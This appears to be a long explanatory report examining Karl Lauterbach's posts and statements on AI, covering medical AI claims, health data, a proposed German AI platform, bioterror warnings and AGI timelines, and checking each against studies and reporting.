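# Karl Lauterbach's posts on X about AI breakthroughs and frontier models

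## Who is Karl Lauterbach, and what record is there of his posts on AI?

Karl Lauterbach (born 1963 in Düren) is a German physician, health economist and Social Democratic politician who regularly posts about artificial intelligence on X. He studied medicine in Aachen, Düsseldorf and San Antonio from 1982 to 1989 and wrote his doctoral thesis at the nuclear medicine institute of the Jülich research centre. The German government's CV of him, *Karl Lauterbach is Federal Minister of Health*, also lists three Harvard degrees in public health and health policy, the last a doctorate co-supervised by the economist Amartya Sen. In 1998 he became head of the Institute for Health Economics and Clinical Epidemiology at the University of Cologne, and he has been on leave from that post since he entered the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, in 2005. His degrees equip him to read clinical trials,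 but none of them is in computer science.

Lauterbach was the Social Democrats' (SPD) health spokesman in parliament from 2009 to 2013 and a deputy leader of their parliamentary group from 2013 to 2019. He became widely known through talk shows during the Covid-19 pandemic. He was federal health minister under Chancellor Olaf Scholz from 8 December 2021 to 6 May 2025. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, near the end of his first year in office. He still sits in the Bundestag, for constituency 100 in North Rhine-Westphalia according to the Bundestag's *Abgeordnetenbiografie von Prof. Dr. Karl Lauterbach* (2025), and has chaired its research committee since 2025. He still chaired it in November 2026, when Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Lauterbach* (2026) covered a speech he gave at a conference.

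### What the research committee can decide

The committee's full name is the Committee on Research, Technology, Space and Technology Assessment. It has 30 members, compared with 38 on the health committee, according to *Ausschussbesetzung Fraktion Die Linke* (2025), a seat list from Die Linke im Bundestag, an opposition party. Like other Bundestag committees, it prepares decisions for the full house. It cannot pass laws, set budgets or give orders to ministries.

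The research committee's influence depends on its role in each case. When parliament refers a paper to committees, one takes the lead and the others advise. The advisory committees send their votes to the lead committee, which then drafts the recommendation to the full house. On 4 March 2026 the research committee led on the government's microelectronics strategy, with the committees for economic affairs, labour, digital affairs and the budget advising, according to an agenda from the Bundestag (2026). Its influence was still limited, because the strategy came to parliament as a government report whose text was already settled. On 20 May 2026 the research committee was one of four committees advising the health committee on a motion about prenatal tests, and its vote was due that day. The Bundestag agenda for that sitting lists Lauterbach as the SPD's rapporteur on the motion.

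Lauterbach's committee shares responsibility for AI with the Bundestag's committee for digital affairs and state modernisation, which could just as well take the lead on an AI bill. A committee chair has one vote, like any other member.

The chair has some influence over what parliament examines. Lauterbach signs the committee's agendas, including the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026) for 10 June. The committee questions the government's expert commission on research and innovation about its yearly report, and it works with the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which studies the consequences of new technologies for members of parliament. TAB's *Constructive working meeting with the rapporteurs group on Technology Assessment* describes a discussion of the office's work programme with the committee's rapporteurs and includes a photo of Lauterbach among the participants.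 Lauterbach said at the November 2026 conference that the committee is also drafting recommendations on how to move research findings into medical care faster.

Much of the committee's work happens out of public view. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026) lists the sitting of 6 May 2026 as closed to the public. The expert hearing of 22 April was open, and the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2026) for it includes the head of the Berlin Institute of Health and the secretary general of the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences. Citizens who want to know what the chair thinks about AI therefore have to rely largely on what he says elsewhere, and X is where he says it in his own words. His office also gives those words weight. A news agency report of 21 November 2026, *Lauterbach wirft Regierung zu wenig Ehrgeiz bei KI-Förderung vor* (2026), introduced him as the former health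 minister and current committee chair when it carried his complaint that Germany lags in AI.

### The account and how its posts survive

Lauterbach posts on X as @Karl_Lauterbach. In 2022 the account won him the Goldener Blogger, a German social media prize, for Twitter account of the year. On the website Backscroll, X user Surya Dantuluri has a language model rank the posts in his own timeline for substance. The site's page *@Karl_Lauterbach* lists the one Lauterbach post that was selected, with 943 likes, 91 reposts and 206 replies. That is a respectable response, but one post from one user's timeline is not enough to estimate his average.

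He writes mostly in German, where AI is "KI" (*künstliche Intelligenz*). His AI posts that survive in quotation are short and use simple sentences. He gives a piece of news or describes an encounter, then gives his verdict, and often adds a demand or a warning. In one, he reports a good meeting with the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, mentions that Wildberger now has Lauterbach's old ministerial office, and says they both think Germany urgently needs its own large AI platform.

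That post also shows the problem with the record. It survives in PPQ's *KI-Guru Lauterbach* (2026), an article of 23 July 2026 on a satirical blog that plainly dislikes him, and the blogger quotes it without a link or date. Wildberger took office in May 2025, so Lauterbach must have written it between then and the article's publication. Later readers can find his posts on X itself for as long as he leaves them up and the platform lets people see them. Otherwise they depend on news reports, blogs and scattered archives, where someone has chosen what to keep. Journalists tend to quote his alarming sentences and satirists his vain ones, so a collection of quoted posts will make him look more alarmed and vainer than his full timeline would.

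Some "Lauterbach posts" are not his. On 14 December 2023, a volunteer wrote a community note (a correction that X users can propose for a post) saying that a post came from a satirical account and that Lauterbach's real account was @Karl_Lauterbach. The Birdwatch Archive (2023), which keeps copies of such notes, lists the note's status a day later as "needs more ratings". X displays a note to everyone only after enough raters with differing views have found it helpful, so most people who saw the satirical post while the note had that status would have seen no warning. The archive has the note but not the post, so it doesn't show what the satirist wrote or how many people believed it was Lauterbach.

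A note in the Birdwatch Archive from the previous month concerns a satirical account that had shared an AI-generated picture, and again directs readers to the real one. In another archived note, from July 2023, a volunteer pointed out that a screenshot showing a "like" from Lauterbach was fake, but thought the joke too obvious to need correcting.

So every quotation needs its account and date checked, and a screenshot can't confirm either. A link is much better, but the account name in it proves nothing because X finds a post by its number alone. The Birdwatch Archive, for example, uses the dummy name "foo_bar" in its links. The number includes the time of posting, so anyone who has it can work out the date even if the post is gone. For the satirical post of December 2023, the number gives a posting time on the afternoon of 13 December, which is consistent with the volunteer's note from the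 next day. PPQ gives no links for its quotations, so nobody can check their dates this way.

### When AI appears in his posts

For the first two years after ChatGPT's release, Lauterbach's traceable statements on AI come from his work as minister, not from X. He wrote a foreword to a brochure on AI research from the Bundesgesundheitsministerium, the federal health ministry. The foreword treats two laws on digital health care and health data as already in place, so he probably wrote it after the Bundestag passed them in December 2023. He also gave a speech in Heidelberg on AI in cancer research, which the medical news service Journalmed reported in *Lauterbach*, and addressed a doctors' meeting on AI, which DocCheck, a website for medical professionals, covered. Allensbach Hochschule's *ChatGPT in the healthcare sector* describes him as a minister who sees both promise and danger in chatbots.

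The earliest AI post with even an approximate date is from January 2025. PPQ quotes Lauterbach as writing in it that the gains from digital medicine were becoming ever clearer as AI supported doctors, and that Germany was catching up after twenty years of very expensive standstill. PPQ also quotes a similar, undated post about better treatment, better research and less bureaucracy. He was still health minister that January, so it was natural for him to approach AI through medicine.

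After he left the ministry in May 2025, Lauterbach also posted about AI outside medicine. In the post about Wildberger, he wrote that without a large platform of its own, Germany would lose "our security and economic future". By 2026 he was also warning about AI in the press. The headline of Jochen Gaugele's interview *Lauterbach* in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, a Cologne newspaper, is his statement that AI could very soon develop substances that terrorists can use. The complaint about Germany's lag followed in November. The interview and the agency report show when he expressed these views, but they are not posts, and nobody should quote them as posts.

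The blogger at PPQ gives a harsher version of this history, claiming that Lauterbach posted about AI on X only once before early 2025 and then discovered it as a fashionable topic that could serve his career. The first claim is factual and could have been supported with a single link, but the blogger gives none, does not identify the early post, and does not explain how he or she searched. The article's dates are also inconsistent. One heading puts Lauterbach's AI "premiere" in January 2025, which contradicts the claim of an earlier post, and a later passage dates his awakening to two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, or about May 2025.

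Two dated AI posts from between November 2022 and December 2024 would refute the count, but none have been found. The closest evidence is a September 2023 community note in the Birdwatch Archive, whose writer disputed that Lauterbach posted only about Covid and linked to one of his posts as proof. The post's ID number dates it to 31 August 2023. The note shows that he had posted about other subjects by then, but not that AI was one of them. The count is therefore unconfirmed. Even his whole timeline would leave some doubt, because the answer depends on whether posts about digital health records or medical data count as posts about AI, and he may have deleted some posts.

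The insinuation in the second half does not follow in any case. Lauterbach wrote and lectured on AI in medicine as minister, so he was interested in it before 2025, whether or not he posted about it.

### Terms, and four questions for each post

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that can write, answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model that spring but is no longer one. A post about "the best models" therefore means something different in each year, which is another reason to establish its date.

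Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Others set the bar higher or lower, so people who agree on what a system can do may still disagree on whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is AI that clearly surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work. The German debate uses the word in much the same way. Fersen (2026), for example, defines it as a hypothetical system that clearly outdoes humans in almost all cognitive tasks. That essay, *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht*, argues against the idea that a country can protect itself from an enemy's "Super-KI" by building its own. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters for forecasts, because someone who predicts AGI by a certain year is not necessarily predicting superintelligence by then.

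A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do by some date. Four questions help readers judge these and other factual statements in Lauterbach's posts.

1. Does the post name or link a source?
2. Is that a primary source, meaning the paper, dataset, company report or law on which the claim rests, or is it a news story about one?
3. Does the post say what the source says? Typical slips are to turn a result on test cases into a result on patients, or "may" into "will".
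4. Has later evidence borne the claim out?

A post can do well on one question and badly on another. He may faithfully report a paper that turns out to be wrong, or be right about something without giving a source. The fourth question also needs a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Readers can check a prediction that AI will do something by 2030, but if he writes "soon", it is hard to show he was wrong, and he should get little credit when it happens.

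The Wildberger post does poorly on this test. In the text PPQ quotes, Lauterbach names no source for the idea that Germany's security and economic future depend on having its own large AI platform, though he may have attached a link that the blogger left out. Without a source, the second and third questions do not apply. The fourth cannot be answered yet, because he did not say how large the platform must be or by when the loss would come. He does state clearly what he wants from the government.

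## What has he said AI can do in medicine, and do the sources support him?

Lauterbach's surviving posts on AI in medicine are the two that PPQ quotes. One, from January 2025, is about Germany's standstill. In the other, which is undated, he promised that with AI "we" would treat patients better and "abolish a lot of bureaucracy". The blogger quotes the January sentence about catching up in full, but gives the one about AI supporting doctors only in fragments and a paraphrase. The paraphrase begins with *wenn*, which can mean "when" or "if", so Lauterbach may have written that AI was already helping doctors, or only that medicine would improve once it did. Neither quotation includes a paper, a figure or the name of an AI system, so readers can only check his claims against other evidence.

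Lauterbach had made much the same point about standstill in 2024, when he opened the Digital Health Conference of Bitkom, the German digital industry association. heise online's *Lauterbach on health data* quotes him as saying that digitalisation had been slow for 20 years and that the electronic patient record, Germany's national digital health file, was now coming "after a successful race to catch up". He said it would start on 15 January 2025. In the January post, he therefore seems to be promoting his biggest project as minister, with AI as one of its benefits.

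Lothar Wieler, the former head of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, also sees the country as far behind in digital health care, as Journalmed reported in *Ex-RKI-Chef*. But when Lauterbach speaks of a "standstill", he leaves out who was in charge. PPQ's blogger makes the fair criticism that the SPD was in government for 16 of those 20 years. Lauterbach was a deputy leader of its parliamentary group for six of them.

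For his views before 2025, this report has to rely on speeches rather than posts. According to DocCheck, he told an event of the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) that deep learning and generative AI interested him most. Deep learning finds patterns in data with many-layered neural networks, and his example was AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure from the sequence of its building blocks. He thought generative AI could produce referrals, medication plans and diagnostic assessments. At the Bitkom conference, he also said that it was increasingly possible to recognise very early cancers from protein patterns in the blood, and that doctors should rely more on AI for second opinions.

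In a column from this period for Allensbach Hochschule, the health management professor Volker Nürnberg describes Lauterbach's view of chatbots and then calls for a label on doctors' letters written with ChatGPT. Nürnberg does not make clear whether the minister wanted the label too.

### Why he thinks the late start helps

As part of the argument behind his posts, Lauterbach wants the doctors' letters, findings and laboratory values in the patient record to go to the Health Research Data Centre, a federal body that already stores the health insurers' billing data. A pseudonymised insurance number would link each person's data, and more than 400 medical registers and genome data would be added later. Researchers apply for access, which depends on the purpose of their research rather than who they are. They then work inside a protected computing environment that the data never leave.

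In the Bitkom speech he admitted that the record had started out with serious faults. But he argued that because it came late, its builders could include newer technology and make the data "AI-ready" from the outset. German practices have about a billion doctor-patient contacts a year, and he expected the resulting health data set to be the "largest", "most representative" and "most interesting" in the world. Journalmed's *Lauterbach will digitale Gesundheitsdatenforschung voranbringen* reports that he hoped for an "explosion" of scientific findings. In his foreword for the Bundesgesundheitsministerium he wrote that his two digital health laws had laid the foundations for "KI-Readiness".

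This is partly right. A latecomer can skip obsolete technology, and the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) agrees that the record can become a basis for AI. Its board notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2025) that the record uses international standards for exchanging data and that machine learning could find new patterns in the record's data.

The weak point is the data, because an AI system learns from them and not from the architecture around them. A record that starts late starts nearly empty, and nobody can add the missing decades later. The insurers' billing data go back further, but they show only the diagnoses and treatments doctors charged for, not scan images or tumour sizes.

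"Most representative" is also doubtful. In the speech, Lauterbach promised records for 70 million insured people, about five in six of Germany's inhabitants, but patients can object. He said such a large collection would be impossible if people had to opt in. Those who object may differ from the rest. Jens Baas, who heads the insurer Techniker Krankenkasse, told the same conference about a late dispute over whether every treating doctor should automatically see billing data, which can reveal, for example, that a patient is HIV-positive. Patients with a diagnosis like that have more reason than others to object, and if more of them do, they will be underrepresented in the research data.

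### Did Google, Meta and OpenAI confirm their interest?

Lauterbach told the Bitkom audience, "We are in talks with Meta, with OpenAI, with Google". He said everyone wanted to use their language models on the German data, though he was also trying to bring German solutions forward. The heise online headline presented this as the three companies "announcing" interest. The article quotes nobody from the companies, and no public confirmation has turned up, so the claim rests on his word.

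The companies' interest is still plausible, because developers want large, well-ordered data sets and Lauterbach did seek contact with the field. Another DocCheck report mentions his plan to invite American and other medical AI research centres to Berlin. But a company can be interested without committing to anything, so the speech is not evidence of a deal.

He also left open, at least in heise online's account, whether a company could take out a model it had trained in the protected environment if the data must stay there. The model would probably be what a company wanted most, and it would contain some of what it had learned from patients' data. *Von ärztlicher Kunst mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), from the doctors' association Bundesärztekammer, raises a related concern and calls for medical decisions to stay independent of third parties' economic interests.

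### Is Germany's health data unique?

Lauterbach said at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg that Germany could become a world centre for AI-based cancer research. His reason, as paraphrased by Journalmed, was that the uniform data and the wealth of information held by the health insurers did not exist "in this form" in other European countries or in the United States.

Taken literally, "in this form" makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since no other country has Germany's insurers. The claim is worth checking if it means that other countries lack datasets as large and uniform as Germany's.

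He has a strong case on size when Germany is compared with the Nordic countries. Denmark and Finland have about six million inhabitants each. A cancer that affects one new person in 100,000 each year would produce about 700 new cases among 70 million Germans but only about 60 in either country, and an AI system needs enough cases to learn about a rare disease. The United Kingdom is closer to Germany in size. England's health service alone serves well over 50 million people, although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own services and keep their own data.

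The claim about uniformity is harder to support. Denmark gave its residents a personal identification number in 1968 and has kept a national register of hospital patients since 1977, so Danish researchers can follow the same person through decades of treatment. They do not need each patient's consent to use the registers. Finland created Findata, a single authority for research access to health data, under a 2019 law. Germany's record became usable nationwide only on 29 April 2025, more than three months after the date in the Bitkom speech, and dpa-AFX (2025) reported that doctors and hospitals would have to use it from 1 October. German patients may refuse the record or limit its use. Patients in England can also keep their data out of research.

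A European ranking of patient records supports the same conclusion. According to a summary in the magazine of medatixx, a company that sells software to doctors' practices, Finland and Denmark lead, as they did in 2016 and 2018, and Germany comes 19th of 26. The detailed scores reflect better on Lauterbach than the rank does. Germany scores very well on its legal framework, which is largely his work, but poorly on what the record contains and can do. Denmark is only average on law but strong on content. The ranking covers patient records, not research databases, so it can't settle the question alone, but content matters more than law for training an AI system.

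The national record still held little content months after its launch. Late in 2025 the trade journal E-HEALTH-COM (2025) welcomed a record that at last deserved the name and saw its use growing, but noted that it could handle hardly any structured data, and even less from hospitals. That is a serious gap for cancer research, because so much cancer treatment takes place in hospitals. The Bundesärztekammer had said more generally in January 2025 that poorly standardised health data makes it harder to use AI in clinical practice.

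The comparison with the United States is better supported. Lauterbach told the doctors' event that the American data network was "completely fragmented", and the country does have many separate insurers and hospital groups. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, is one large exception. It covers more than 60 million Americans, and researchers have linked its bills to cancer registries for decades. Older people get most cancers, so the American lag is smaller in cancer than in medicine generally.

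The claim is about half right. Germany's insurers hold an unusually large body of billing data in a common format, but Denmark had uniform national data, and good access to them, long before Germany. Lauterbach has since named obstacles that better data would not remove. In November 2026 he told a conference that German basic research was excellent but slow to reach patients, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt. He blamed a shortage of venture capital, saying that sums on the American scale were "hardly possible" in Germany, and the European Medicines Agency, which he said was often much slower than its American counterpart.

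### Does AI improve treatment?

The best German evidence for his promise of better treatment comes from breast cancer screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared the usual double reading of mammograms with double reading supported by AI. They had data on 119 radiologists and 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites, a very large sample for a study of AI in everyday care.

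*German-based PRAIM Study Demonstrates that AI Significantly Enhances Breast Cancer Detection* (Dillard, 2025) reported that detection was about 18% higher with AI, with no increase in false positives. According to EMJ's *AI-Enhanced Mammography Screening Shows Promising Results in Nationwide Study*, radiologists called back slightly fewer women for further tests with AI (37.4 per 1,000) than without it (38.3 per 1,000). An after-the-fact analysis suggested that AI could cut the reading workload by 56.7%.

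However, the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of examinations may have differed in other ways, which random assignment would have prevented. Finding more cancers also does not necessarily save more lives. According to CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, Eisemann and colleagues left for later research how many cancers appear between screening rounds and how advanced tumours are when doctors find them in later rounds.

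The study came out on 7 January 2025, the same month as Lauterbach's post, but nothing in the post's surviving text indicates that it was his source. The study concerns a program that reads images, so it supports him on AI in diagnosis but provides little evidence about ChatGPT.

The Bundesärztekammer, the doctors' own organisation, takes a similar view of imaging to Lauterbach's. Its statement says AI can already interpret images in pathology, radiology, ophthalmology and dermatology safely and efficiently. For example, software flags CT scans that may show bleeding in the brain so that a radiologist can look at them first, which is useful on a night shift.

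Language models have a more mixed record. They now get near-perfect results in tests of medical knowledge, but a study covered in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* found that the benefit disappeared when ordinary people asked them for advice. GPT-4o, one of the models the article mentions, dates from 2024 and is far behind today's best. But the problem was in how people and the models communicated, and more medical knowledge may not fix that.

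Another team tested whether ChatGPT could tell people how urgently they need care. The researchers gave 22 versions of the model 45 real patient cases, ten times each, for a total of 9,900 assessments, as HealthCapital reported in *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*. The model had to choose between emergency care, a visit to the doctor and self-care. The best version was right 74% of the time, and accuracy had improved only slightly since GPT-4, according to *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints*. The models typically erred by sending people with harmless complaints to a doctor. This is safer than underestimating how urgently someone needs care, but it would add to the load on practices that Lauterbach hopes to relieve.

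Neither study refutes him, because he wrote about AI supporting doctors and both looked at advice for patients. A doctor can catch an error that a patient would miss, but how reliably doctors do so is less certain. At the event where Lauterbach praised generative AI, the medical ethicist Eva Winkler presented figures showing that when the AI was wrong, inexperienced doctors became half as likely to reach the correct assessment, and experienced doctors fell from just under 90% correct to just under 70%, according to DocCheck. AI second opinions, as he proposes, help only if the doctor can tell a good one from a bad one, and Winkler's figures suggest that even experience gives limited protection. In December 2026, the German Society of Internal Medicine was still urging a level-headed use of AI (*DGIM mahnt zu besonnenem Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026).

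Few German doctors were using AI when he wrote. In a 2025 survey of more than 600 doctors by Bitkom and the doctors' association Hartmannbund, 12% of those in practices reported using it for diagnosis. In hospitals, 18% of doctors reported some use, twice as many as in 2022. "Catching up" reasonably describes that trend, though from a low base.

### And the bureaucracy?

The survey figure is even lower for paperwork, with 8% of doctors in practices reporting that they use AI in administration, for instance to simplify workflows. The Bundesärztekammer mentions language models that draft discharge letters, and practices that are trying out AI for administrative tasks. By June 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt had reported on an AI agent for hospital doctors in *KI-Agent könnte Dokumentationsbelastung und Burnout von Klinikärzten reduzieren* (2026). The title's "could reduce" is a weaker claim than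 Lauterbach's "will abolish".

He is probably right that AI will save doctors time typing, since language models are good at drafting routine text. But that would not abolish bureaucracy. A program can fill in an insurer's form in seconds, but someone still has to check it, and only lawmakers, insurers and hospital managers can decide to drop the form.

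## What has he said about frontier models, and how soon does he expect AI to surpass people?

None of Lauterbach's surviving posts names a frontier model. No traceable post of his deals with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025, or Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, or with the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in autumn 2026, though each would have given him good reason to write about a frontier model. He may still have posted about them. The AI posts that survive were copied by the blogger at PPQ, who had little reason to copy a plain remark about a new model.

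A post about R1 would have been the most useful. DeepSeek published the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with suitable computers could download R1 and run it without depending on an American company. Lauterbach later warned about this dependence, but his one known AI post from that month is about medicine. The blogger also claims, again without a link, that Lauterbach kept quiet while the EU was regulating AI models. Even if true, this shows little about his position, because he was then a minister in a government that voted for the EU's AI Act.

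Lauterbach's traceable views on general-purpose AI come from one post on X about a German AI platform, an interview about terrorism, and remarks to the magazine Der Spiegel about funding.

### Why does he want a German AI platform?

In a post about his meeting with the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, Lauterbach claimed that Germany would lose its security and economic future without a large AI platform of its own. He did not explain how, writing only that the two had talked "intensively" about AI and agreed on the need for such a platform. He posted this sometime between May 2025 and July 2026.

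The date matters because on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned only on 1 July. Lawfare gives this account in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A German manufacturer that had built its customer service on one of those models would have had to find a replacement immediately and use it for almost three weeks. Lauterbach had a recent example of the danger if he wrote his post in July, but anticipated it if he wrote in 2025. The quoted text does not mention the order, so it does not show that the order was his reason for writing.

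He was more specific in November 2026, when he spoke to Der Spiegel after visiting AI companies and laboratories in the United States and China. According to the agency report *Lauterbach wirft Regierung zu wenig Ehrgeiz bei KI-Förderung vor*, he wants Germany and Europe to develop ambitious AI models of their own. That narrows the meaning of "platform", which could also refer to data centres or a service that gives companies access to other people's models.

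In the same remarks he said he fears that German industrial companies will become more dependent on the leading American models. In his view, companies that use these models lose know-how to them and help to train and improve them, which makes the companies need them even more. This makes Germany even easier to blackmail, he said. He compared the process to a hypodermic needle drawing off the country's economic lifeblood.

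The blackmail argument is the best supported. The June order showed that one American ministry can take a leading model off the market within a day. Nothing suggests that the order was aimed at Germany, but the US government could threaten to do the same in a trade dispute.

Lauterbach's claim about know-how is too sweeping. Since 2023 OpenAI has said that it does not train on what business customers send through its API unless they agree, and other providers offer similar terms. A factory's drawings therefore do not automatically become training data for the next model. Knowledge can still leave more slowly, through joint projects with AI providers and through engineers explaining which tasks the models fail at. Companies' fees also pay for the next generation of models. Lauterbach would have a stronger case if he talked about these things.

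It is also unclear how much a German model would help. Developers train nearly all large Western models on chips designed by American companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Washington controls the export of advanced chips too. A German model would keep running if the Americans cut off access to theirs, but its successor would need new chips. Companies could also protect themselves for less money by keeping a downloadable model like R1 in reserve, but the strongest such models are Chinese, and their makers can stop publishing new ones at any time. So his argument holds for having some model under European control, but it leaves open whether that model has to be one of the world's best, and the dispute about money depends on that.

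### Is the government's plan too small?

The government shares his sense of urgency. In August 2026, the agency report *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026) said the government aimed to become number three in AI and had apparently given up on the very top. By early November, the government saw itself under strong time pressure against the United States and China, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* ("The window is closing soon", 2026).

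Lauterbach thinks third place on these terms is worth little. He called Wildberger's push for more data centres the right strategy but not ambitious enough, since it would make Germany "at best" a small player on the margins. He said people in the two leading AI nations see Germany as an onlooker and a customer. Lauterbach's own party had joined this government in 2025, so he was criticising his own side as well as Wildberger, a Christian Democrat.

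Nine days later Wildberger said that Europe could still catch up (Rhein-Zeitung, *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich*, 2026). Lauterbach had said the same, but only if Germany invests far more than the government plans. Both men think that Germany needs its own AI and that it is not too late, but they disagree about how much Germany must invest.

Lauterbach has not named a sum. He spoke only of "other sums", which makes his criticism hard to test against a budget. For a sense of scale, in early 2025 OpenAI and its partners said they would invest 500 billion dollars in American data centres over four years, and the European Commission proposed a fund of 20 billion euros for a handful of very large AI computing centres. If Europe has to match the American figure to compete, Germany cannot do it alone, and "ambitious" would have to mean a joint European effort with a great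 deal of private money.

How good a model is needed depends on which of his two fears one takes more seriously. For security, a model somewhat behind the best would do, because it would be there to keep hospitals and factories working if the better ones became unavailable. The government's third place could be enough for that. It may not be enough for the economy, because customers can easily switch to the best model, so a company in third place might earn little even with a good product. Lauterbach doesn't separate the two fears in the post or in his remarks to Der Spiegel, and he asks for the more expensive solution to both.

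He also overstated the history when he said he was dismayed that, for the first time, Germany was not playing a substantial part in shaping a new technology. Germany did little to shape the smartphone, the search engine or the social network either, and it did contribute to AI. A standard method for processing language before today's models goes back to work at the Technical University of Munich in the 1990s, and researchers at another Munich university helped develop the technique behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He is right that the companies building the leading models are elsewhere. His tone has changed a good deal since he was health minister, when he told an audience in Heidelberg that Germany could become a world centre of AI-based cancer research, as Journalmed reported.

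### The warning about terrorists

Lauterbach's most alarming statement on AI is that it can "very soon" develop substances that terrorists could use. This was the headline of his September 2026 interview in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, and no X post with the same claim has turned up. He names no model, study or year in that statement.

Its meaning depends on the word "develop". If it means proposing a harmful substance on a computer, software could already do that before he wrote. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who work in drug discovery, reported that their software could propose toxic molecules as well as useful ones. They published the result as a warning and made none of the molecules. If "develop" means making the finished substance, a program can't do that alone. Somebody still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and many attempts would fail at that stage. Most specialists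 worry about a case between these two, in which a chatbot helps a person with little training get further than they would have got without it.

AI companies have taken this last case seriously for some time. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give such help. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for a large group of governments, said several companies had taken similar steps for the same reason. Lauterbach's "can very soon" is a prediction and goes further than "could not rule out", which describes uncertainty about existing models. But his view of the direction of the risk matches the assessments, and a minister or committee chair would be reckless to wait for certainty.

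On 11 September, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI-Firma* (2026) reported that an AI company had blocked activity connected with possible bioweapons research. This is some evidence that people try to misuse the models, or at least behave in ways that look like it, but not that they would have succeeded.

Lauterbach could also have cited the Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a technology assessment that his own committee submitted and wrote a foreword to. It is dated 10 June 2026, about three months before the interview, and covers the security risks of research that combines biotechnology and AI, as well as the spread of biological weapons. He may have had it in mind when he spoke to the newspaper, but the quoted sentence does not refer to it. A link to the assessment would have helped readers check his frightening claim.

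Researchers were making related demands that autumn. *KI in der Medizin und Biologie* (2026), published by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, covers a call for several layers of safeguards in a field where AI can help find new drugs but could also be misused. Several layers are needed because a chatbot's filter will sometimes fail, so companies that sell biological materials should also check their orders, and laboratories should check who is working there. This proposal is more useful to a legislator than the warning alone because it identifies places where a law could help.

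### The committee and AI agents

The committee also took up the newer subject of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by browsing the web, writing software or sending messages. The Bundestag page *Sicherheit von KI im Zeitalter von KI-Agenten* (9 October 2026) is about an expert discussion on how safe AI is now that such agents exist.

No post or statement by Lauterbach about this discussion has turned up. The choice of topic is weak evidence of his view, because a committee chair normally settles the agenda with the parliamentary groups. It does show that his committee was dealing with AI systems that act as well as those that answer questions. His known warnings are all about what people or states might do with AI, or that they might withhold it from others. He has not warned in any traceable statement that AI systems might escape human control.

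### When does he expect AI to surpass people?

Lauterbach has not defined AGI or superintelligence, or given a date for either, in any traceable post, speech or interview. He has commented only on the speed of AI progress, and those comments are less definite than they sound.

"Very soon" applies to one dangerous ability. A specialised program could have that ability and be useless at everything else, so the warning does not imply that AI will soon match people in general. The platform post implies that AI will become essential to the economy and to security, but electricity is essential to both without surpassing human intelligence. His statement that Europe can still build competitive models even suggests that he does not expect superintelligence within a year or so. If he did, he would have little reason to recommend a European building programme that would take several years.

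Since at least December 2023, German specialists have publicly discussed whether AI could surpass people. That month, the AI researchers Holger Hoos, Kristian Kersting and Marcus Liwicki and the ethicist Jessica Heesen briefed journalists at the event behind the Science Media Center's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023). They spoke on progress towards AGI and on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lauterbach's traceable statements from his years as minister are about doctors' letters, cancer and health data, and don't address either subject.

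*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, explains why dates for AGI are hard to pin down. It describes AGI as AI that does not yet exist and that would process information, learn and act flexibly across different contexts, much as people do. But definitions range from useful abilities to conscious experience, and some people use the term as a promise of progress while others treat it as a risk or as science fiction. A politician who gave a year for AGI without defining it would therefore tell readers almost nothing, and Lauterbach has at least avoided doing that.

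Since then, AI has become better than nearly everyone alive at proving mathematical theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim that certain problems are too hard for computers to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to settle since 1859.

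Results on other tests are more mixed. People can solve all the tasks in ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The best AI models scored under 1% in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved all the tasks, but only with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the test's makers, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

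If the definition is based on useful abilities, the network's claim that it "does not yet exist" is already less convincing and may soon be wrong. No mathematical proof could settle the matter if the definition requires consciousness. Lauterbach's "very soon" fits the pace of 2026 well, but he applied it to terrorism, so he can't claim to have predicted the rest.

### Is he repeating company marketing?

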